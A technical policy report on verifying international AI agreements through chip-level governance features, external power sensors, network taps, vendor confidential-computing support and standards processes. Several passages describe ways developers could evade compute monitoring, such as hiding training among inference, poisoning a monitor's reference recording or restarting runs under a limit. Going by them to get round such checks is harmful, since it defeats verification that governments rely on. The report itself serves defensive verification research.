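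The message format is easier to specify. Suppose chip 1 performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip 2, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, chip 1 would count its own 2,000 operations twice and report 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by sending a log with a separate entry for every contributing chip. When two entries for the same chip differ, the receiver keeps the higher one, so the log adds up to 3,000. Each entry uses 16 bytes for the chip's session number and 12 for its count, so a log for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes.

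An owner might stop a run just below the limit and feed the partly trained model into a "new" run as ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could accept outside data only if an auditor had seen its hash three months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, reaching 10²⁷ would then take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

The table compares what a specification could settle for each feature with what would remain specific to each design.

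| Feature | What a common text can fix | Where accelerators differ |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Its open design, rule format and the signatures an update needs | Link speeds, cooling and the shape of the enclosure |
| Workload certificate | Fields, hash functions, snapshot interval and certificate counter | Memory layout, private instruction formats and rounding |
| Bandwidth limit | Bytes per second, averaging period and links covered | How many chips form a group and how they connect |
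| Operation count | Formula for each step, weight of each number format and log entries | Built-in counters, sparsity and low-level programs |

### Cost, time and unsolved problems

Petrie and Aarne think an outside research effort costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working flexHEG. Their estimates for the main parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years.

| Part | Person-years |
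|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows tampering | 2–10 |
| Study of existing processors, then an open design | 12–44 |
| Language for declaring work, with checks and translation tools | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of the rules | 4 to more than 10 |

If the parts fit existing servers easily, deployment could follow within two to four years. If makers had to build them into new accelerators, Petrie and Aarne expect that 3.7 to 7.9 years would pass before those chips replaced older ones in frontier AI development. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. A prototype that measures power use exists, but Ansari notes that nobody has published how much routing all of an accelerator's traffic through a guarantee processor would slow the accelerator.

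Another kind of usage limit would spread thousands of tiny licence-checking blocks through the accelerator, so that an attacker would have to defeat them all. Ansari reports that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), leading accelerator designers would have to do substantial work to add them. To get a licence, the chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which could worry owners of data centres with no outside connection. The licence messages could follow a common format, but each maker would have to fit the blocks into its own circuits, where a rival would find them hardest to inspect.

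A more basic problem with certificates is that system software must recognise which numbers in memory are a model's weights, even if the developer has disguised them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an open research problem.

### Sensors and network taps outside the chip

Inspectors could avoid many of these problems by measuring accelerators from outside with equipment they build themselves. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on previously unseen AI models. Training stands out mainly because the power draw dips when the chip updates the model's parameters.

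They then disguised training in four ways. The best disguise hid short updates to a small set of parameters among ordinary inference, and software developed without examples of it caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a developer who escaped detection would still need more chips or more time.

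*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of cheating. Inspectors record the GPU's supply current during permitted work and later look for readings that differ. On one H200 with a very small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so a real system would need a much lower rate or a way to combine readings before anyone investigated.

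The method also depends on an uncontaminated reference recording. When Kimpson added just 18 short stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors must therefore control the chip while they make the recording. They would also need separate recordings for a Huawei accelerator, since both power studies used only an H200.

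Monfared and colleagues send the GPU timed puzzles. A chip that is secretly running other work solves them more slowly, even if neither its firmware nor the server can be trusted. They present the results as indicators of use, not proof. The puzzles also consume power and computing time.

Network taps give inspectors evidence about the data itself. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for every cable between a data centre's accelerators and the outside world. The gateway hashes all traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, and a passive optical splitter lets the operator check that it sends them nothing else. The inspectors can later pick hashes at random and demand that the operator reproduce the data behind them in a guarded facility. If the operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported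 record.

The gateway can work without any processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The gateway aims to stop the results of secret training from leaving the building through the cables. It doesn't prevent the training itself, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out.

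### When outside measurement is enough

Power sensors and gateways could make a common chip specification unnecessary for a rule that lets certain declared data centres run models but not train them. They work on accelerators that lack governance features, and inspectors don't need the maker's keys or firmware to use them. This is a large advantage when American inspectors check Huawei chips or Chinese inspectors check Nvidia chips, because a dishonest maker can falsify a chip's own report much more easily than the current in a cable.

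Measuring chips from the outside works less well when a rule depends on an exact amount of computation or on which model the chips trained. A reading of electrical current shows that training is under way, but not whether a run has reached 9 × 10²⁵ or 11 × 10²⁵ operations. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the fastest links are proprietary and would have to be redesigned or modified to add a tap. Inspectors would then need the maker's help, as well as the keys to any encrypted traffic. A tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

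Sensors also can't cover a data centre that inspectors don't know about or aren't allowed to enter. A chip that needs a valid licence would stop working there, if its protections held. An agreement that relies on chips shutting down therefore still needs features inside the chip or its enclosure.

Inspectors can check the two approaches against each other. If an accelerator's signed report shows ten idle hours while the measured current indicates training, they know something is wrong without having to trust the chip. The sensors would need their own common specification, covering where the probe goes, how often it samples and who may see the recordings. Accelerator makers would need to do little more than leave the power cables accessible, but the inspecting states might have to make and install a sensor for every chip, possibly millions in total.

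## What each accelerator maker implements today

Nvidia, AMD and Huawei all document accelerators that have a built-in identity and check their firmware at start-up, which is the minimum a common specification would need. Beyond that, Nvidia publishes enough for a customer to check a GPU's signed report, Huawei describes similar functions without naming the protocol behind them, and AMD mostly lists features by name.

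In the table, "not stated" means that the documents discussed below it do not show whether the chip has the feature. The table omits Intel, Hygon, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Alibaba and Baidu, which also design accelerators, but this is not evidence that their chips have or lack these features.

| | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | AMD MI350X and MI400 series | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | In the GPU, with a signing key fused at the factory | Implied by DICE on the MI350X; design not stated | In the accelerator, with another in the server's management chip |
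| Secure boot (only signed firmware runs) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measured boot | Yes | Implied by DICE on the MI350X | Yes, with further measurements while running |
| SPDM | Yes; version not stated for GPUs | Not stated | Not stated |
| TDISP | Described, but all modes released by August 2025 used staging buffers | Not stated for GPUs; AMD has a version for its server processors | Huawei offers its own PCIPC |
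| Confidential mode | Yes | Not stated for the MI350X; named without details for the MI400 | Yes, called NPU TEE |
| Algorithms | AES and ECDSA; SM not stated | Not stated | Not stated for Ascend; the Kunpeng 950 processor accelerates SM |
| Verification without the maker's service | Partly: the verifier can run locally but needs Nvidia's reference files | Not stated | Not stated |

### Nvidia's confidential mode

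Nvidia burns a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, and that hardware prevents changes to it, once loaded, until the next reset. A location check in this firmware would have the same protection, but only Nvidia could add it.

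The confidential mode needs an Intel or AMD processor that can protect virtual machines. It used staging buffers in every configuration that NVIDIA (2025) listed in its August release notes. Moving to TDISP would also require any PCIe switch between the processor and the accelerator to pass the encrypted traffic.

The same release notes list the firmware versions that enable the mode on the H20 and H800, two GPUs that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. So some Nvidia chips in China could already sign reports for a foreign inspector if their owners cooperated.

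Nvidia has also extended the mode on chips it was already selling. In August 2025, a protected virtual machine could use only one Blackwell GPU, a limit Nvidia called temporary. Nvidia now documents protection for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, with encryption on the NVLink connections between them. The encryption circuits were presumably in the B200 from the start, and new software made them usable.

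Nvidia advertises that models run at up to 98 per cent of normal speed in its confidential computing mode. In Nvidia's own test of a 397-billion-parameter model on a B300 server, the mode reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, and only two of the 14 results reached the advertised figure. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the mode's extension to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and to whole racks of 72 GPUs.

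### Nvidia GPUs at Alibaba Cloud

Chinese operators already use SPDM, at least with American chips. When one of Alibaba Cloud's protected servers in Beijing starts, the Nvidia driver opens an SPDM session with the GPU and establishes encryption keys. On the largest servers, the attestation software then checks eight GPUs and the four switch chips that connect them.

Alibaba's sample output shows that the attestation uses SPDM, but not which version. The setup commands for the eight-GPU servers load software for ECDSA signatures and elliptic-curve key exchange, but no equivalent for China's SM algorithms. A Chinese company was therefore willing to offer customers attestation based on American algorithms, though a Chinese government verifier might not accept it.

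In Nvidia's confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or the user sets a "ready" bit. Alibaba's setup instructions for single-GPU servers have this bit set automatically at start-up, before the customer has attested anything. That does little harm to tenants, who can wait for the attestation result before they send any secrets. But inspectors could not rely on the bit to enforce an agreement that allowed only attested chips to work, because the owner can set it.

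On the eight-GPU servers, the usual status command normally returns "OFF" even when protection is working, so the customer has to query a different setting to check. An inspector's software could therefore easily misclassify a protected server as unprotected. A common specification would need to define one status field with the same meaning on every product.

### AMD's shorter descriptions

AMD's May 2025 datasheet for the MI350X lists secure boot, secure updates and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation". Since the GPU uses DICE, it must have its own secret and a way to measure firmware. AMD does not state which protocol carries the attestation, which algorithm signs it or how a customer would check it. The datasheet also does not mention Caliptra, which AMD helped develop.

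The next generation added features, but AMD explained them in little more detail. When it launched the MI400 series in July 2026, AMD (2026) announced secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs. A month later, at the annual chip conference Hot Chips, AMD named confidential computing as one of the series' themes, but ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) records no details. AMD expected large deployments of the MI455X in the second half of 2026 and plans to release the MI430X, a version for scientific and government computing, in 2027.

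AMD has documented the processor's side of the connection, SEV-TIO, much better than the GPU's side. AMD helped develop TDISP and promotes it as a common way to extend protection from processors to accelerators. AMD's own GPUs will probably support TDISP eventually, but a specification should not rely on that support until AMD documents it.

### The protected area on Huawei's Ascend

Huawei (2025) describes its accelerators much more fully in a security white paper from September, though it doesn't specify which Ascend models have each function. The chips have a root of trust, secure boot and DICE, as the American designs do. They also measure important files, access rules and their own state during operation, not only at start-up.

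Ascend has a protected area for confidential work called NPU TEE. It blocks the server's operating system and administrators from the accelerator memory that holds the model and the customer's data. The chip clears this memory before starting work for another customer, much as TDISP requires. Ascend can also produce a measurement report containing its identity and security status.

An SPDM verifier would need the same information, but Huawei's chapter on Ascend does not mention SPDM, the report's format, the signature algorithm, or where an outsider would get the root key and reference values. Ascend may already respond to SPDM challenges, or it may use a private protocol for the same purpose. If it uses a private protocol, Huawei would probably only need to add an SPDM interface in firmware, since the chip already has an identity and measurements to report.

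Another function, PMCC, scrambles a model's weights with secret values tied to one accelerator, so the scrambled copy runs only on that chip. Huawei says PMCC reduces speed by around 5 per cent, or by less than 1 per cent if it protects only the customer's data. An agreement could use this method to keep an approved model on declared chips, but the scrambling would make it harder for inspectors to find and identify the weights in memory.

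### Kunpeng processors and the PCIPC passthrough

Huawei also sells Ascend together with its own server processor, Kunpeng. In this pairing, each chip has a root of trust and a protected area, and a security protocol on the bus connects the two areas. This design resembles TDISP, which has a trusted security manager at each end, but Huawei does not publish the messages the chips exchange.

Arm-based servers on the market in 2025 lacked full hardware support for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Huawei therefore built virtCCA, which uses an older Arm security feature to provide CCA's main functions and keeps its interfaces compatible with CCA. Documentation for Huawei's newer Kunpeng 950 processor lists remote attestation, protected device connections and acceleration of China's SM cryptographic algorithms. A Huawei server could therefore run SM algorithms on the processor even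 if its accelerator didn't support them.

PCIPC, a control module inside Huawei's Kunpeng processor, departs much further from TDISP. Huawei argues that the need for new chips, slow updates to the bus standard and an immature ecosystem limit TDISP's progress. With PCIPC, only the processor needs security hardware. PCIPC keeps a separate address table for each protected device, which lets the device exchange data with its assigned virtual machine and blocks the server's administrator. The device can be a GPU, an NPU, a network card or a drive, and it uses its usual driver. In Huawei's tests with storage drives, protected virtual machines were as fast as ordinary ones.

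| Step | SPDM and TDISP | Ascend paired with Kunpeng | PCIPC with an ordinary device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the accelerator | It signs a challenge | It has a DICE identity; protocol not stated | Not required |
| Report its firmware | It signs its measurements | It produces a measurement report; format not stated | Not required |
| Protect the link | Both ends encrypt | A security protocol runs on the bus; details not stated | The processor blocks other software; the device need not encrypt |
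| Fix the settings | The accelerator locks its interface | Not stated | The processor controls the address table |
| End the job | The accelerator erases confidential data | The accelerator clears its memory between customers | Not stated |

PCIPC doesn't require a device to have an identity, which is convenient but is a weakness for inspectors, because the device could be different from the one the owner declared. Someone with a probe could probably also read the traffic on the bus. An American inspector would have to rely on the Kunpeng processor for any claim about the accelerator attached to it.

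This difference need not prevent a common specification, because inspectors mainly need responses from the accelerator itself. Nvidia could use TDISP and Huawei could use PCIPC, as long as both companies' accelerators responded to the same SPDM challenge and reported their open links.

Huawei Cloud also plans to store measurements and private keys across several roots of trust, so that a fault in one would not compromise a whole cluster. This would protect against accidents and outside attackers, but it would not reassure a rival state if Huawei controlled all the roots.

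### GuardAIn, a firmware change to a finished chip

Huawei researchers have tested how much a maker can add to an accelerator after manufacture. *Ascend-CC* (2024) described confidential computing on a Huawei Ascend 910A, and the project later became GuardAIn. In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues changed the chip's firmware and related software, adding about 2,000 lines of code, without changing its circuits.

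1. The model's owner and the data's owner each agree on a secret key with the accelerator. They encrypt their files, and the server copies the files to the accelerator.
2. When the server gives the command to run the model, the firmware cuts off the server's access to that part of the accelerator's memory.
3. The firmware checks that the server has not added, removed or reordered any operations.
4. General-purpose cores on the accelerator decrypt the model and data, and the AI cores run the model.
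5. The accelerator encrypts the result before it lets the server read it.

Unlike Nvidia's confidential mode, GuardAIn does not need a protected virtual machine. A verifier has to trust the accelerator but not the server's processor, so rival states would have one fewer chip to examine.

| Test on the Ascend 910A | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Running GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), 50-token input | 16% |
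| Running GPT-Neo, 2,000-token input | 0.9% |
| Running Llama 2 and Llama 3 models (7 to 13 billion parameters) | Generally under 0.1% |
| Training NanoGPT (162 million parameters) | 0.16% |
| Training ResNet-152, an image model | 0.0003% |
| Loading GPT-Neo | 50 to 71%, or about 0.17 seconds |

The percentages shrink for larger models and longer inputs because the computation grows faster than the amount of data to encrypt. Loading a model takes noticeably longer, but an operator normally loads it once and uses it many times.

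These results depended on features the 910A already had: a secret key in its fuses, a security module, measured boot, cores with instructions for fast encryption, and firmware that could control which memory the server could reach. An update could not give a trustworthy identity to a chip that lacked a factory secret, because anyone who obtained a key delivered in software could copy it to another machine.

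The prototype also protects only one accelerator at a time. The cores encrypt up to 6.1 gigabytes a second in small pieces and about 1.6 in larger ones, but the link between two 910A chips carries 60, so encryption in firmware would be roughly 10 to 40 times too slow. Dhar and colleagues conclude that protecting this traffic would require dedicated encryption hardware. Large training runs depend on such links, so the tiny overheads in the table do not apply to those runs.

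GuardAIn could also be a starting point for governance features, although the researchers did not build any. Its firmware inspects the list of operations before the accelerator runs them. Similar firmware could keep a signed record of the work, or refuse to start without a valid licence. The record would have to describe the calculations rather than rely on the names of a model's layers, which developers can replace with random text.

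Only Huawei could release such an update, because the chip rejects firmware that Huawei has not signed. An owner might reinstall an older signed version that lacks the governance feature. GuardAIn reports the firmware version during attestation, so an inspector who requested attestation would detect the change. A usage limit that has to work between inspections would also need the chip to reject older versions.

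### What firmware can add and what needs new silicon

An update can add a governance feature to existing accelerators if they already have the necessary circuits. The table shows whether they do for each main feature of a common specification.

| Feature | An update could be enough if the chip has | New hardware is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM identity and measurements | A factory secret and measured boot | Chips that lack either |
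| SM2 and SM3 beside the American algorithms | Room for the code and a protected place for a second key | A second identity created at the factory; fast SM4 encryption on links |
| Location check | A signing key, with server software to relay messages | Faster replies sent directly from the chip; stronger protection of the key |
| Workload record | Firmware that handles every job | Counters that the chip lacks; checks independent of the maker's firmware |
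| Usage limit or licence | Firmware that can refuse jobs, and protection against older versions | A limit that survives a physical attack |
| TDISP | Link encryption circuits, with a compatible processor | Chips without those circuits |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Encryption circuits on those links | Chips without them, such as the Ascend 910A |

Identity, firmware measurements and a basic location check are the most realistic requirements for chips already in use. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs provide the first two. After an update, recent Ascend chips and AMD's MI350X could probably provide them in the same format, if the MI350X's firmware can handle SPDM messages. A workload record would take more development, but GuardAIn suggests that firmware can check each job with little overhead on a single chip.

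Firmware features would be most useful where the owner has little reason to attack the chip or where inspectors can visit often. The stronger versions in the right-hand column are necessary against a state that might extract keys or open the package, but they would take years to spread because new chips have to replace old ones. A specification could therefore define a basic level for existing chips and a stricter one for new designs, with a date after which makers could sell only chips that meet the stricter one.

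## Standards bodies, sanctions and cipher laws

American and Chinese engineers would need a forum for writing both levels of the specification together. They already share most of the organisations that produced the existing parts, and neither US sanctions nor Chinese encryption law stops them from working on a public text. But US rules limit what American engineers can tell Huawei during the drafting, and Chinese rules limit which algorithms some Chinese customers can use.

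### Eight places to write the text

| Organisation | Who may join | Who decides | Patent terms | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Computing Group (TPM, DICE) | Companies, for a fee | Member companies, under a board | RAND | Huawei and Lenovo have had board seats |
| DMTF (SPDM) | Companies, for a fee | Member companies, under a board | RAND | Alibaba and Lenovo engineers contributed to SPDM |
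| PCI-SIG (TDISP) | Companies, for a fee | A board that members elect | RAND, between members | Huawei has a company number |
| Open Compute Project | Companies, for a fee | Project leads and a steering committee | Mostly royalty-free | Alibaba, Tencent and Inspur have been members |
| CHIPS Alliance (Caliptra) | Companies and non-profit bodies | For Caliptra, its four American founders | The code licence includes patents | Two seats on the alliance's board, no visible role in Caliptra |
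| IETF (EAT, CoRIM) | Any individual, without membership | Rough consensus, without formal votes | Participants must disclose patents they know of | Huawei engineers are among CoRIM's authors |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1 | National standards bodies | One vote per country | Free or RAND | China votes |
| ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency | States, with companies as non-voting members | States, mostly by consensus | Free or RAND | China is a member state, and its companies are active |

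RAND stands for "reasonable and non-discriminatory". The patent owner may charge a royalty but must offer a licence to everyone on similar terms.

Governments normally have no vote in the company-run groups. The IETF would find it hardest to exclude a sanctioned company's engineers, because it has no formal membership and they take part as individuals. The ITU gives governments the most direct control, which fits China's system better than America's. In the United States, the private sector leads standards work and the government mostly advises, according to an export rule in the Federal Register (2024). American chip makers would probably resist moving the work to the ITU.

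DMTF is the natural body to standardize the messages, since a governance report could extend its SPDM standard. The IETF already has formats for claims and reference values. Governments would have to decide who runs the landmarks for location checks and when a failed check leads to an inspection, because neither body could.

Chinese involvement in some standards bodies may have weakened. The Trusted Computing Group's page on its Chinese activities lists conferences from 2016 to 2022 and none since, though the group may have stopped updating it.

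### The fast-track route to an ISO/IEC standard

TPM and SPDM both began as industry specifications and became international standards without ISO or IEC committees drafting them. JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, calls such a document a Publicly Available Specification (PAS). ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023) describes how a PAS becomes an international standard.

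1. The industry group applies to become a recognised submitter, and the countries that take part in JTC 1 vote on the application for 12 weeks. Recognition lasts two years at first, and JTC 1 can extend it by five years at a time.
2. The group submits its finished specification with a report that explains it. It does not have to rewrite the text in ISO's format.
3. After eight weeks for translation, the national bodies vote on the draft for 12 weeks.
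4. If their comments call for more than editorial corrections, JTC 1 holds a meeting at least ten weeks later. National delegates and the submitter can attend.
5. If the meeting agrees on changes of substance, the national bodies vote again for eight weeks. Otherwise the text can go to publication.

The translation and first ballot take 20 weeks. A meeting and second ballot bring the total to about 42 weeks, including up to four weeks to revise the text. SPDM took about 13 months from the start of the ISO project to publication. According to the foreword to the SPDM standard, ISO/IEC (2026), DMTF prepared the text and JTC 1 adopted it by this procedure.

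States that did not write the text get a vote, a chance to comment, and a fixed edition that the industry group cannot change alone. The procedure would also help a country defend a requirement for SPDM in imported accelerators against a complaint from a foreign maker. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules presume that a measure complies if it follows a relevant international standard, according to a former WTO head quoted in slides from IACR, an association of cryptographers.

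The same states have little power over the content. The submitter can ask for the text to stay unchanged throughout the process and can withdraw it any time before publication. JTC 1 is responsible for later editions but may let the submitter's group maintain them, as long as JTC 1's representatives can take part.

OASIS, another recognised submitter, told members in an email that a PAS ballot goes to the whole of JTC 1 and not to SC 27, the subcommittee of security experts. It said it would not accept substantive technical changes, because its members had already approved the work. It planned to send SC 27 a draft for comment before the ballot. Germany was complaining about this kind of procedure when it said it had too little time to discuss TPM 2.0.

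Of the bodies in the table, only the Trusted Computing Group and DMTF appear among the 18 current submitters in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Approved PAS Submitters* (2025). The list also includes the Joint Development Foundation, which Trust over IP's *Process for acceptance/approval of ToIP developed specifications JTC1 Publicly Available Specifications (PAS)* describes as part of the Linux Foundation. *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (Newberry, 2023) explains that the Joint Development Foundation is the intermediary between its projects and JTC 1. It might therefore be able to submit a text from the CHIPS Alliance, another Linux Foundation project, but the Joint Development Foundation's recognition as a submitter expires in December 2026 unless JTC 1 renews it.

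None of the 18 submitters is Chinese, but China, like the United States and any other country that takes part in JTC 1, can propose an existing document for a similar fast-track vote. Both routes work well for approving a text that China and the United States have already written together, but poorly for winning over a country that had no part in the drafting.

### What American engineers may tell Huawei

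Under US export rules, sharing controlled know-how with a foreigner counts as an export, even in conversation at a meeting. On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. American engineers on standards committees with Huawei then had to worry that explaining a technical proposal would break the law. BIS has since changed the rules several times.

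| Date | What BIS allowed | What remained a problem |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Work with Huawei on 5G standards, under a temporary licence | The licence expired in August 2020 |
| June 2020 | Release of some low-level technology to Huawei in "standards organizations" | Narrow definitions; other listed companies |
| September 2022 | Release to many other listed companies; some cryptographic technology | More than 400 companies that BIS had listed under other provisions since June 2020 |
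| July 2024 | Release of the same kinds of technology to any recipient, by taking it outside the export rules | More sensitive technology, including that for advanced AI chips |

The earlier versions had harmed the companies BIS wanted to help. According to the Federal Register, American firms stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and those bodies began to see the United States as a less suitable place to meet. One organisation expected its lawyers to forbid it from attending any meeting where a listed company might be present. A source quoted in WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* said companies sometimes did not know who would be at a meeting until they arrived. BIS concluded that losing American influence over standards was a greater danger than releasing low-level technology.

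The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* explains the current rule's three tests. The exchange must serve the development or use of a standard. The technology or software must be in a permitted category, such as items not on any control list or certain cryptographic functions. The standard must already be public, or the participants must intend to publish it.

The BIS text in force in August 2026 does not list AI-chip technology among the permitted categories. The table applies the tests to some exchanges that a common specification might need.

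| Exchange with Huawei | Probable position under US rules |
|---|---|
| A draft message format for a location check | Allowed, if it reveals no controlled chip technology |
| Help with the cryptography in a public attestation protocol | Allowed, if it falls within the listed cryptographic categories |
| Notes on why two products fail to work together | Allowed for permitted technology, even after the standard is out |
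| The unpublished design of an AI chip's security circuits | Needs a licence if it is controlled AI-chip technology |
| A sample accelerator for a joint test | Ordinary export rules apply, because the exemption covers only technology and software |
| A draft that governments intend to keep secret | Not exempt, because nobody intends to publish it |

The rule permits most of the work on the written specification but little examination of a rival's chip. Makers can discuss how a device should report its firmware, but Nvidia could not rely on the exemption to show Huawei's engineers how it protects the key inside a GPU. The publication test also gives the two governments a reason to keep the specification open, though they could issue special licences for a confidential part.

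In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, organisers will have to check the ownership of more participants before any exchange that the standards exemption does not cover.

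### China's rules on commercial encryption

Chinese law mainly affects which products customers can use. The Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, divides encryption into core and ordinary encryption, which protect state secrets, and commercial encryption, which protects other information. An accelerator in a company's data centre would usually come under the commercial rules.

The law is looser than the system that Li and Liu described in 2015, which required a certificate for any product whose core function was encryption. Certification is now voluntary for most commercial products, but compulsory for those that affect national security or the public interest and appear in an official catalogue. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, must use commercial encryption where regulations require it and have its security assessed. Some imports need a licence, but ordinary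 consumer products do not.

The law promises foreign-owned companies equal treatment and forbids officials from forcing encryption companies to hand over source code. But assessments strongly favour SM2, SM3 and SM4, so a state data centre might reject the attestation Alibaba offers its commercial customers, which uses American algorithms.

A Chinese national plan from 2021 aimed to adopt more than 85 per cent of international standards as national ones. Cryptography is an exception because the state wants ciphers that it controls, and this is likely to continue with post-quantum algorithms. In February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited proposals from around the world for a new generation of them. A common specification should allow for the resulting algorithms, whose key sizes and message lengths may differ from those of the American ones.

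### WAPI and the ballot of 2006

China's wireless security standard, WAPI, is an example of a country asking others to approve a text it wrote alone. China submitted WAPI in October 2005 for a fast-track vote alongside 802.11i, the security standard from the US-based engineering association IEEE. The five-month ballot ended in March 2006.

| Proposal | Support among ISO members | Votes in favour |
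|---|---|---|
| WAPI | 22% | 8 |
| 802.11i | 86% | 24 |

The percentages come from InformationWeek and the vote counts from CERNET, China's education and research network. Together they imply that about 28 countries opposed WAPI and four opposed 802.11i, the American text, on which some others abstained.

Opponents complained that China had developed WAPI largely in secret and had not disclosed some of its security algorithms, and they worried that it would not work with existing wireless equipment. China had earlier tried to make WAPI compulsory at home, and had given only 11 Chinese companies access to the technology, according to Redmondmag's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected*. Foreign makers would have had to partner with one of those companies. China dropped the requirement after the US government objected.

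Chinese officials blamed "obstruction from the monopoly groups" in the industry and said diplomatic ties with the United States had influenced some votes. The Chinese group behind WAPI announced an appeal and accused IEEE of unethical behaviour, according to *ISO Says "No" to WAPI, China is Not Amused*. Some ISO members reported lobbying, which gives the complaint some basis, but WAPI's undisclosed algorithms gave even a neutral country a good reason to vote no.

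The project continued after the defeat. New Zealand's standards body thought parts of WAPI could be valuable additions to future standards, and IEEE offered to help combine the two approaches. China formed an alliance of 22 organisations, including Huawei and Lenovo, to promote WAPI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 6's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008) shows that the proposal was back before another JTC 1 subcommittee by November 2008.

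### Simon and Speck and the decision of 2018

An American proposal met the same objection. In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices with little computing power, and it submitted them to ISO in October 2014.

Many delegates distrusted the NSA because of Dual EC, a random number generator that it had promoted and that standards bodies later withdrew. Dual EC used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. From a secret number *s*, it calculated *s* × *Q* to produce its output and *s* × *P* to produce the next secret number. The standard did not adequately explain where *P* and *Q* came from. Anyone who had chosen them so that *P* = *d* × *Q*, and had kept *d*, could do this calculation:

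*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

That person could work out the next secret number from a short stretch of output and predict all the output that followed. The output would look random to everyone else. After this, delegates wanted a reason for every constant in an NSA design.

All seven German experts were "very concerned" about Simon and Speck, according to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*. In October 2016, most individual delegates at a meeting in Abu Dhabi supported the ciphers, which sent them to a vote by country. The ciphers fell one vote short of the required two-thirds majority. In March 2017, the Americans handed out a 22-page explanation of the design and a summary of attempts to break it.

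*How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (Ashur and Luykx, 2018) says the explanation came too late and left questions open. Ashur, who represented Belgium, told Tech Monitor that the NSA had refused to justify choices such as the matrices that Simon uses to expand its key. SC 27 dropped the ciphers in April 2018. Another ISO/IEC committee published them later that year in standards for radio tags, so they were rejected for general use but not for every ISO standard.

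Nobody had published a practical attack on the full ciphers, and defenders could reasonably argue that years of public analysis were better evidence than the designers' account of their motives. But outside analysts can miss a weakness that a designer has hidden, and delegates lost little by refusing because other ciphers were available.

According to Dunkelman, ISO standardised Streebog, a Russian hash function, without asking for its full design rationale. When critics asked why the opponents seemed to accept Russian and Chinese algorithms, Ashur replied that one reason was the NSA's hostile behaviour during the process.

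WAPI and the NSA ciphers both failed because their sponsors withheld design information and then asked other countries to trust the result. Opponents did not have to prove that either design contained a backdoor. A governance specification would face even more suspicion, since its purpose is to give outsiders information about a country's chips. Its writers should explain every constant, or derive it from a public formula that leaves no room for choice. They should also have SC 27 review the text before any PAS ballot, which would otherwise bypass the experts most likely to find a problem.

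### What each maker would gain

Cost is unlikely to decide whether a maker joins. If a common profile added $10 million to the cost of developing each chip generation, a company that sold 5 million chips would pay $2 per chip, and one that sold 100,000 would pay $100. Both amounts are small compared with the price of a data-centre accelerator, which can be tens of thousands of dollars.

Nvidia has more control to lose because its customers now rely on its own verification tools. A common specification would make it easier for them to also manage chips from AMD or Huawei. Nvidia might still prefer a common specification to several incompatible national requirements. But if US rules differed by company, as Huizenga's text would allow, each maker would have a reason to negotiate its own terms instead.

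AMD and Intel have smaller market shares and a stronger interest in open interfaces that let buyers switch suppliers. Intel helped develop SPDM and publicly supports its post-quantum version, as StorageNewsletter reports.

Huawei would gain little from joining under present conditions. It would remain on the Entity List and still be unable to sell accelerators to American cloud companies, and it might have to disclose more about its firmware. Its best commercial reason to join would be sales in other countries, where operators of data centres with both Nvidia and Huawei chips might want one verifier for both. The Chinese government could also order Huawei to take part as China's side of an agreement, and would probably want something in return, such as access to American data centres for its own inspectors.

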